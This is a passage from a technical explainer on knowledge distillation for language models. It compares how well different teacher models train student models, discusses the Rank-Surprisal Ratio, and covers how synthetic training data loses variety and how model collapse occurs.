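The largest comparison is by Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, who paired 11 teachers with 5 students. Each teacher wrote reasoning traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student, a base model, trained on one teacher's traces at a time. The team repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. This is part of their table, in order of the teacher's own score:

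| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
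| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

The highest-scoring teacher was not the best one for any of the five students. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was a better teacher for all five than the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, outscored Magistral-Small by 17 points but was a worse teacher for every student.

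Yang and colleagues measured these relationships with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and gives 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with students' scores averaged only 0.23 for the teacher's own score and 0.01 for its size. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was a mediocre teacher even for the Qwen students, so sharing a model family did not guarantee good teaching either.

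### A comparison that the strongest teacher won

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, reached the opposite conclusion using prompts from the same OpenThoughts 3 dataset. They were training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the Chinese company Kuaishou, and compared QwQ-32B with two versions of R1, from January and May 2025:

| Student's benchmark | QwQ-32B as teacher | R1, January | R1, May |
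|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 44.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |

The May version of R1, the strongest of the three, was the best teacher on every test. It was well ahead on both years of AIME, but its lead on LiveCodeBench was only about 2 points, which could be noise. The comparison may not be perfectly even, because the May figures come from an early version of the team's main model. But the student's large gain on AIME from a better version of the same teacher is good evidence that a teacher's strength can matter a lot.

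The results for QwQ-32B and the older R1 are harder to reconcile with those of Guha and colleagues, because R1 was the better teacher here on two of the three tests. This may be because the students were different. In Yang and colleagues' table, R1 trails QwQ-32B by 4.7 points when the student is Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the student Guha and colleagues used, but by only 0.3 points when the student is Qwen3-14B. However, R1 trails by 5.4 points with Qwen3-4B, so a newer student doesn't always remove R1's disadvantage.

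Su and colleagues attribute their result to the stronger teacher's more accurate and coherent answers, but accuracy probably explains only a small part of it. In a separate experiment, they trained students on either correct answers alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. When the training problems were easy, students trained on the mixture scored 4.8 points lower on AIME 2024 than those trained on correct answers alone. When the problems were hard, they scored 1.7 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise.

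Guha and colleagues found that checking mathematics answers with a GPT model did not help. With datasets of equal size, students trained on the checked answers averaged 40.0 percent, and students trained on a random selection averaged 41.6 percent. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the accuracy of a teacher's traces and its students' scores averaged 0.33. A long trace that ends in the wrong answer may still contain many useful steps.

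### The capacity-gap explanation

The usual explanation for a strong teacher's failure is a capacity gap, meaning the teacher is so far ahead that the student cannot learn well from it. Researchers had reported such gaps in knowledge distillation before *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) reported the same problem with reasoning traces.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes how Li and colleagues tested this. They compared a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, and a teacher that wrote short reasoning with one that wrote long. They trained students of several sizes on mathematics problems, keeping only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. Each student therefore saw the same problems, which made the comparison of the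 reasoning itself fairer.

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments with the original code and data, and added the students' scores from before training. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The students were instruction-tuned models that already had considerable mathematical ability, so the original comparison largely showed which teacher reduced the students' performance less.

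This also undermined the remedy Li and colleagues had proposed, which was to mix traces from both teachers. Their code updated the student only a tenth as often when it trained on the mixture. Once Kajitsuka and colleagues equalised the updates, the large teacher's traces alone did as well as the mixture or better. The mixture's earlier advantage probably came from changing the student less.

They then looked for tasks on which a small model had more to learn. From BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, they chose 15 on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 points above the students'. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had 14 and 72 billion. This time, each student trained on every problem its own teacher had solved, as it would in practice.

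Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the 15 tasks. On eight of those, the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students, and its advantage shrank or disappeared as the students grew, as expected from a capacity gap. The gap was less common in other settings. It appeared on 2 of 10 tasks in comparisons of short and long reasoning, and on 1 of 5 with teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family.

The effect of keeping only shared problems shows up in the averages over all 15 tasks and four student sizes:

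| Training data | Students of the 14B teacher | Students of the 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem that the teacher solved | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Only problems that both teachers solved | 65.7 | 64.3 |

Filtering removed 12.7 percent of the larger teacher's examples and 4.8 percent of the smaller one's. The larger teacher led by half a point before filtering but trailed by more than a point afterward. So its traces were slightly less useful to these students on the same problems, but it made up for this by solving more problems.

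The extra problems mattered most where the teachers differed most. In a task that involves completing a sequence of brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 of the training examples and the smaller one solved 49. The average gap between their students was 18.5 points, but it fell to about 3 when both trained on only the 44 examples that both teachers had solved. Datasets this small exaggerate the value of a few dozen more correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, every teacher supplied the same number of traces, so a stronger teacher did not have this advantage.

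Kajitsuka and colleagues also tried three tasks with smaller differences between teachers and students. The results show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 7B | 95 | 73 | 88 |
| Object counting | 0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 |
| Object counting | 7B | 82 | 55 | 56 |
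| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.5B | 29 | 53 | 41 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 7B | 75 | 87 | 88 |

The smallest student scored 31 points higher on arithmetic with the larger teacher than with the smaller one, even though the larger teacher was vastly bigger than the student. The same student learned more about pronouns from the smaller teacher. Both teachers made the 7-billion-parameter student far worse at object counting. Each figure comes from a single training run and about 100 test questions, so small differences mean little, but the arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that small students need small teachers.

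Yang and colleagues' table provides another test of the capacity-gap explanation. If R1 is too advanced for weak students, it should do worst with the weakest. But Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest scores of the five students, and R1 was almost tied for its best teacher. GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher even for Qwen3-14B, the strongest student. A capacity gap exists on some tasks, but something else must also make a model's traces hard to learn from.

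### Measuring how well a trace suits a student

Yang and colleagues propose that a good trace is unfamiliar enough to teach the student something but not so unfamiliar that the student can't absorb it. A common way to measure familiarity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives each token:

$$s_k = -\log p(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

Low surprisal alone is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Of six teachers for Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small produced the traces with the lowest average surprisal, 0.55, and the student reached 47.6 percent. Traces from Qwen3-8B had a higher surprisal, 0.65, but the student reached 52.0 percent. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B had a surprisal of 1.36, and the student reached only 42.7 percent.

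The researchers therefore also look at a token's rank, $r_k$, which is 1 if the student considers it the most likely next token, 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. Their measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), divides the total rank of a trace's tokens by their total surprisal:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, r_{\max})}{\sum_k s_k}$$

The cap, $r_{\max}$, is 100, so a few extremely unlikely tokens can't dominate the total. Lower values are better.

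Suppose a student gives a token a probability of 0.9. The token ranks first and has a surprisal of 0.11, so its ratio of rank to surprisal is about 9.5. The student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.0001 that ranks 60th has a surprisal of 9.2 and a ratio of 6.5. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second has a ratio of 0.87. This ratio is low because the student would seldom write the token but already ranks it among the main alternatives, and the measure is designed to favor such tokens.

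Averaging these ratios token by token would not work on real traces. If the student is almost certain of a token, the token's surprisal is close to zero and the ratio can reach the millions. Dividing the totals avoids this because it gives more weight to tokens with higher surprisal.

To check the idea, Yang and colleagues simulated a student whose predictions combined a dominant pattern with a rarer one that it had also learned. They then drew tokens from different sources:

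| Source of the simulated trace | Average probability | Average surprisal | Average rank | Average token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's dominant pattern | 0.41 | 1.38 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Student's rarer pattern | 0.10 | 2.73 | 4.31 | 1.30 |
| Unrelated pattern | 0.08 | 4.73 | 11.57 | 2.23 |
| Student's overall distribution | 0.35 | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.62 |

Traces from the rarer pattern and the unrelated one have similar average probabilities, but the rarer pattern's tokens rank much higher, which gives that pattern the lowest ratio. The measure can therefore distinguish the two in simulation. Because the simulation involves no learning, it can't show that a real student learns more from the rarer pattern.

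Yang and colleagues tested this on the 55 pairings by ranking the 11 teachers for each student, once by the RSR of their traces and once by the student's score after training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.82 for every student. The next best measure, a quality score based on word frequencies, averaged 0.65, and surprisal averaged 0.49. A sample of 200 traces per teacher worked as well as all 5,000.

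The result is impressive but may somewhat overstate how well the measure works. Lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 cut the average correlation to 0.70, and removing the cap had almost the same effect. The measure therefore depends on a setting that might need to change for other models. The training data was also all mathematical, and the researchers have no theory of why this ratio should work.

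### Choosing a different teacher for each problem

The same measure can pick the best teacher for each problem. Yang and colleagues had 33 traces for every problem, three from each of the 11 teachers, and kept only the one with the lowest RSR for the student in question:

| Student | Random trace | Lowest-RSR trace | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
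| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

The selected traces were much better than random ones. They also beat traces from the best single teacher for four of the five students, but never by more than 1.2 points. So most of the benefit comes from avoiding unsuitable traces, and a developer who already knew the best teacher would gain little by adding traces from the other ten.

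The method is also wasteful, since it discards 32 of every 33 traces. Routing each problem to a suitable teacher before generating an answer would use less compute, but RSR can't do this because it needs a finished trace to score.

A second experiment used RSR to choose one teacher from a pool of six for a whole dataset, using only 200 traces from each. RSR ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for all five students. That model was the best teacher for three of them and close to the best for the other two, but it also had the highest benchmark score in the pool, so picking the strongest model would have given the same answer. RSR was more useful for finding the second-best teacher, where choosing by benchmark score would have led to the much less suitable Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

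### Hidden and shortened reasoning

Raoof and colleagues did not test why GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor teacher. One conjecture is that the student saw what Codex did but not most of its reasoning, because Codex is a closed model. The GLM and Kimi teachers all have open weights.

The web-agent experiments by Lù and Reddy make this plausible. Their student lost about three quarters of its gain when they removed the teacher's reasoning, and an effect that large could turn a strong teacher into a weak one. But they used a different teacher and different tasks, so their experiments can't confirm what happened with Codex.

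A comparison of chart datasets also suggests that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. In the *ChartVerse* experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each of several datasets. CoSyn, which came from the proprietary model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has no reasoning traces, lowered the student's average from 53.9 to 51.0 percent. The ChartVerse dataset, which has traces from a 30-billion-parameter open model, raised the average to 57.8 percent.

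Liu and colleagues report totals that work out to about 5 tokens per question for CoSyn and about 6,500 for ChartVerse. The datasets also differ in their charts and questions, and ChartVerse's answers are more reliable, so CoSyn's missing reasoning is only one of several possible causes.

Hidden reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The GPT-OSS models have open weights, and Yang and colleagues trained on their full traces, yet both were poor teachers for all five students. Their traces had unusually high surprisal for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the teachers' reasoning is unlike the student's own. Codex comes from the same company and might have the same problem, but nobody has measured the surprisal of its trajectories.

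The length of a reasoning trace doesn't by itself determine how well a student model learns from it. When Yang and colleagues chose the longest of the 33 traces for each problem, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.2 points higher than with random traces and Qwen3-14B scored 1.2 points higher, but the other three students did slightly worse. When Guha and colleagues instead chose the shortest of R1's answers to mathematics questions, the student averaged 41.1 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for a random selection. Modest differences in length therefore matter much less than whether the trace includes any reasoning.

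### Weak teachers in pretraining

A weak teacher can even help a stronger student during pretraining, provided the student also learns from ordinary text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this with a teacher's full probabilities instead of its writing. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages with a mixed loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

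The first term is the usual pretraining loss, and the second is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and at $\alpha = 0$ the teacher has no influence.

Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and with six amounts of training data. They tried up to six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best. The table shows the relative change in the student's accuracy, averaged over 15 benchmarks, compared with ordinary pretraining:

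| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The smallest teacher helped even when it had seen fewer tokens than the student would. A teacher with the same size and training budget as the student, and only a different random seed, also helped. These gains depended on how much weight the teacher got relative to the real text. The best weight for a weak teacher was usually 0.2, so most of the training signal still came from the real text, which can correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

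At the other end of the scale, making the teacher stronger stopped helping. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted text best but improved the student's benchmark accuracy less than the 1.7-billion-parameter model did. These reversals are modest. The student's accuracy without distillation was about 40 percent, so the difference between gains of 4.3 and 2.8 percent is only about 0.6 percentage points. Benchmark accuracy was also the noisiest of Lu and Liu's three measures, and reporting the best of several weights may have inflated all the gains slightly.

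The finding also has a practical limit. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens is the same size as the student and scores 43.2 percent, which is higher than the student scores after learning from it. A developer who already had that teacher would use it instead of training the student. Weak teachers are more relevant to training a large new model, when the best available teacher may be a smaller one from the previous generation, but Lu and Liu's main experiments are at a much smaller scale.

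These results are more like those from the experiments on rewriting web pages, where a source document supplied the facts and making the teacher larger than a few billion parameters helped little. They don't apply directly to SFT on a teacher's answers, where the teacher's text is usually the only target and nothing in the loss corrects a wrong answer.

### Choosing a teacher in practice

A developer should first check whether the student needs a teacher for the task. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest giving the teacher and the student a few worked examples and comparing their accuracy on the task. In their experiments, distillation usually helped when the teacher was more than 30 points ahead and was unreliable when the lead was 20 to 30 points. The threshold is only a rough guide, but the test takes almost no compute compared with training, and the developer needs the student's original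 score anyway to tell whether training helped.

If one candidate teacher solves far more of the training problems than the others, it is usually the best choice. Kajitsuka and colleagues estimate, from just two tasks, that the extra data becomes decisive when a teacher solves roughly 1.3 times as many problems. When the candidates solve similar numbers, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will teach better. It makes sense to include a smaller, cheaper model in the comparison and to prefer teachers whose full reasoning is available.

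The most reliable test is to train the actual student on a small dataset from each teacher. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 trajectories took 160 GPU-hours, so comparing five teachers would take 800, not counting data generation. RSR could shorten the list of teachers first, at least for mathematics, since it requires only a few hundred traces and no training.

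A developer should look at the scores for each kind of task as well as the average. Guha and colleagues were right to choose QwQ-32B for their eight benchmarks as a whole, but someone who had the same mathematics questions and cared mainly about programming would have done better with R1.

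## How teacher-generated data loses variety

Even a well-chosen teacher can produce a dataset with too many similar answers. A student trained on it sees the common kinds of questions and solutions many times and may never see the rarer ones. Some variety disappears before the teacher writes anything, and several ordinary pipeline steps remove more.

### Where the variety goes

A teacher's own post-training has usually reduced the variety of its output. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the base model and the instruction-tuned model that most developers would use. Each wrote 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, which were converted into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between pairs of problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned one, so the tuned model's problems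 were more alike. When the two models wrote 500 messages in the style of 20 online discussion groups, the base model covered 19 of the groups and the tuned model at most 14.

Human taste may be partly responsible for the loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in the people who compare answers for preference training. They tend to choose familiar text over unusual text, and training then makes the model more likely to produce familiar text.

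Sampling settings narrow the output further. Suppose a teacher solves a type of word problem by algebra 60 percent of the time, by working backwards 30 percent and with a diagram 10 percent. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1 to avoid odd or mistaken answers. This raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Many also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely options until their total probability reaches a threshold and drops the rest. With a temperature of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.9, the teacher's three methods fare as follows:

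| | Algebra | Working backwards | Diagram | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After temperature 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| After top-p of 0.9 as well | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 |

The last column is the entropy of the choice of method in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if the teacher used all three methods equally and 0 if it always used the same one. After both steps, the student's training data contains no diagrams, however many answers the developer buys.

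Real samplers apply these settings to each token rather than to a whole method, so the exact numbers would differ. The settings are realistic, though. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used the same two values for every teacher in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*.

If the developer randomly samples one answer per prompt, about 73 percent of the problems will have an algebraic solution and 27 percent will have one that works backwards, but no problem will have both. If the developer asks for the teacher's most likely answer instead, every solution will be algebraic.

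A teacher will also tend to return to the same situations if every prompt for a new problem uses the same template and the same few examples. Formatting may reduce variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work showing that chat templates, the fixed markers placed around each turn of a conversation, reduce variety by themselves.

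Filters can remove unusual items that survived the earlier steps. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues showed GPT-4o one synthetic item among three real ones and asked it to pick the one of lowest quality. Random guessing would miss the synthetic item 75 percent of the time, but on some datasets GPT-4o missed it more often, picking a real item instead. The researchers attribute this to uncommon examples in real data, which a judge can mistake for bad ones. A developer who filtered data with such a judge would discard those examples.

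### What the measures miss

Texts can differ in wording, meaning, method or final answer, and each common measure of variety captures only some of these. The simplest counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

This measure takes little compute and works on any text, but it counts paraphrases as variety. For example, "The apple costs two dollars" and "Each apple is priced at $2" have no three-word sequence in common. The score also depends on length, because longer texts are more likely to repeat sequences. Self-BLEU, a related measure, scores how much each text overlaps with the others, so a higher score means less variety.

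Embedding similarity recognises paraphrases and n-gram counts don't, so one measure can show variety falling while the other shows it rising. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from a base model with stories from its post-trained version. The post-trained model's wording was more varied, with a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar to each other, with the average distance between embeddings falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

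Embeddings can also miss variety. A general-purpose embedding model may represent an algebraic solution and a diagram similarly because both are about the same objects. Havrilla and colleagues recommend subject-specific measures, such as the order of operations in a mathematical solution, where it is practical to develop them.

Entropy is a clear measure of variety in the example above because the three methods are already labelled. Without labels, researchers usually compute it over tokens or final answers. A change of wording can raise entropy over tokens, and entropy over final answers can rise because the model makes more kinds of mistakes.

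Another approach is to look at pass@k with a large $k$, on the assumption that a model with more varied solutions will eventually solve more problems. This detects the loss of a method only if the student gives fewer correct answers as a result, because pass@k for a given problem depends only on the chance that a single attempt is correct. A student that uses three methods and a student that uses only algebra get the same pass@k if both are right 80 percent of the time.

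Models with almost the same pass@k can differ in how varied their correct solutions are. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with SFT on its own shortest correct answers, so neither had a teacher. On GSM8K, their pass@32 scores were 96.9 and 97.2 percent, respectively. But the reinforcement learning model's correct solutions scored 0.436 on distinct-3, a measure of variety in wording, compared with 0.512 for the other model's. The reinforcement learning model also wrote longer solutions, but cutting every solution to 157 words left nearly the same gap in distinct-3.

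The same experiment shows that counts of unique answers can mislead. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3, while SFT raised it by about 0.6. Each GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so any other answer is an error. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers from each model, the difference in variety shrank to 2–3 percent.

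### The trade-off with quality

Havrilla and colleagues' finding that quality helps most on familiar tasks and diversity on unfamiliar ones rests on several kinds of experiment. In one, Bukharin and Zhao selected instruction data with a score that combined the two:

$$o(S) = \alpha\, q(S) + (1-\alpha)\, d(S)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of a selected set $S$, $d$ is its diversity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With the number of examples fixed, a higher $\alpha$ gave better but less varied examples. Models trained on the high-quality sets did better overall on a benchmark of everyday instructions, but those trained on the varied sets did better on the hardest instructions.

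Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures. The highest-quality sets tended to be the least diverse. Classifiers trained on those sets did well on test images of the same kind, but classifiers trained on more diverse sets did better on an unfamiliar collection. In another project, researchers trained language models on some of more than 1,600 types of instruction and tested them on the rest. Adding types improved the results considerably, but adding examples beyond 64 per type helped little.

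These experiments cover different kinds of data, and only some of it came from a teacher model, so they are better evidence of a general tendency than of a precise rule for distillation. The survey also lists cases where more diverse data was associated with worse performance.

A dataset can become more varied by becoming less like real data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made seven synthetic datasets for each of two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They controlled variety by changing the number of story topics or the share of paraphrased questions, and kept dataset size constant. They then trained models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters on these datasets and tested how well the models predicted real examples. Predictions generally improved with variety but were never as good as those of models trained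 on real data. The most varied story dataset was also the least similar to real stories.

### Students before and after training

Students become less varied after training on a teacher's answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. They measured each student's Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100:

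| Student | Stories, before | Stories, after | Short instructions, before | Short instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap between answers rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and on the short instructions it more than tripled for four of the students. The exception was Qwen3's stories, which were already repetitive because its earlier post-training made it try to reason instead of just writing. A language model judge rated the answers higher after SFT, and the average grade for Llama's stories rose from 3.5 to 4.7 out of 5.

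This experiment doesn't test whether human answers would have had the same effect. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B either on the human answers or on its own answers to the same questions. They then used perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, to measure how predictable the fine-tuned models' outputs were to the original Llama. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

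The original model's answers had a perplexity of 1.30. This fell to 1.26 after training on synthetic answers from the same model and rose to 2.68 after training on human answers. Human-written data therefore moved the student away from its usual output, while the synthetic data kept it slightly closer. But high perplexity can also reflect awkward or mistaken text, so not all of the increase is useful variety.

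Karouzos and colleagues located the loss more precisely by testing Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The Think version received SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both then went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning. Several other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

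For each version, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained:

| Version | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

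The Think version lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in SFT alone. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of teachers, which is plausible because training on more sources brought some of the variety back. But the two SFT datasets also differed in content and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

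Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56 percent of the time and the Think version 93 percent, so more of the base model's variety could come from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83 percent of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of short programming problems.

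The loss of variety is harder to dismiss in open-ended work such as story writing. The researchers estimated the effective number of different stories among 16 samples, which ranges from 1 if all are the same to 16 if none are alike. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both the Think and Instruct versions. Yet a judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's. Training therefore helps a reader who wants one good story but creates a problem for a developer who wants 10,000 different ones.

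Turning off the Think version's written reasoning made the model less accurate on hard tasks and did not restore the variety of its answers. The loss of variety therefore came from what the model had learned rather than from the format of its responses.

More training on the same data makes the narrowing worse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes sampling 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem at successive points in the SFT of a 2-billion-parameter model. As training went on, the solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic steps and meaning.

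### Why one answer per problem matters

A student model can become narrow even if its training data is balanced overall. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two datasets of GSM8K solutions, each half in ordinary language and half in Python code. One dataset showed each problem in only one of the two styles, while the other showed each problem in both.

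For students trained on one style per problem, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large $k$ rose at first and then fell sharply. For students trained on both styles for every problem, pass@k fell only slightly. The students trained on one style per problem also increasingly favored one style for a given question, while the others continued to use both.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a solution shows which method its writer chose but not why, so a student has to guess the reason and may pick up on an accidental feature of the question. They tested this with a puzzle in which a model follows a chain of equations to a target value. A model working forwards has to choose a branch at the start with no hint about which one leads to the target, while a model working backwards from the target never has to choose.

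Students trained on forward solutions lost coverage at large $k$ as training continued, and they became as confident in wrong branches as in right ones. Students trained on backward solutions quickly reached nearly perfect scores and stayed there. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the decline, so the direction of the solutions did not cause it.

The researchers could recover at least some of the missing solutions. When they made a trained student begin its answer with a token drawn at random from its eight most likely first tokens, pass@k at large $k$ improved substantially. This worked better than raising the temperature. The trained models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, but Nguyen and colleagues saw a related effect in DeepSeek's distilled models, including one with 8 billion. Starting with "Okay" led these models to check their work and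 backtrack, while other openings led to shorter, more direct solutions.

Reasoning models do not always lose coverage. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from and found no consistent decline. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. However, ten attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since Yue and colleagues found that base models outperformed their RL-trained versions only with many more attempts.

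### Model collapse

These losses all happen in one round of training, but over several rounds they can build up into model collapse, the progressive loss of rare content when each model trains on the previous model's output. In the example of the three methods, suppose that each student copies its training data perfectly and then becomes the next teacher, with the same sampling settings. The share of algebra rises from 73 percent in the first student to 80 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third. In the next round, algebra alone passes the top-p threshold of 0.9, so the fourth student learns only algebra.

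Rare content can disappear through random sampling alone. If 1 percent of a teacher's answers mention some unusual fact, a random sample of 100 answers will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A student trained only on a sample that misses the fact cannot pass it on.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in work published in 2024. According to Zhu, Lin and colleagues, the first model trained on real data, and each later one trained only on text from the model before it. Performance worsened over the generations, and the rarest content in the original distribution, its tails, disappeared.

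Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that collapse does not occur if real and synthetic data accumulate. If one of the original 100 examples contains a rare fact, and nine later rounds each add 100 synthetic examples, at least one in 1,000 examples still contains the fact. In the earlier set-up, where new data replaced the old, the fact could disappear entirely.

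Dohmatob and colleagues found that collapse could occur even when only 1 percent of the training data was synthetic. Zhu, Lin and colleagues attribute disagreements about collapse largely to differences in the scenarios that researchers study, and point out that many of the studies don't hold the quality of the synthetic data constant. In their own experiments, adding moderately varied synthetic data to a small amount of real data improved the student, as long as the synthetic data stayed close to the real examples, but highly varied data made the student worse.

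Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in one stage of SFT, after pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens. Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He regards it as mostly a failure of a single model training repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, which developers avoid by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. That describes current practice reasonably well, but it does not cover losses within a single round, such as Olmo 3's.

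### Wider prompts and personas

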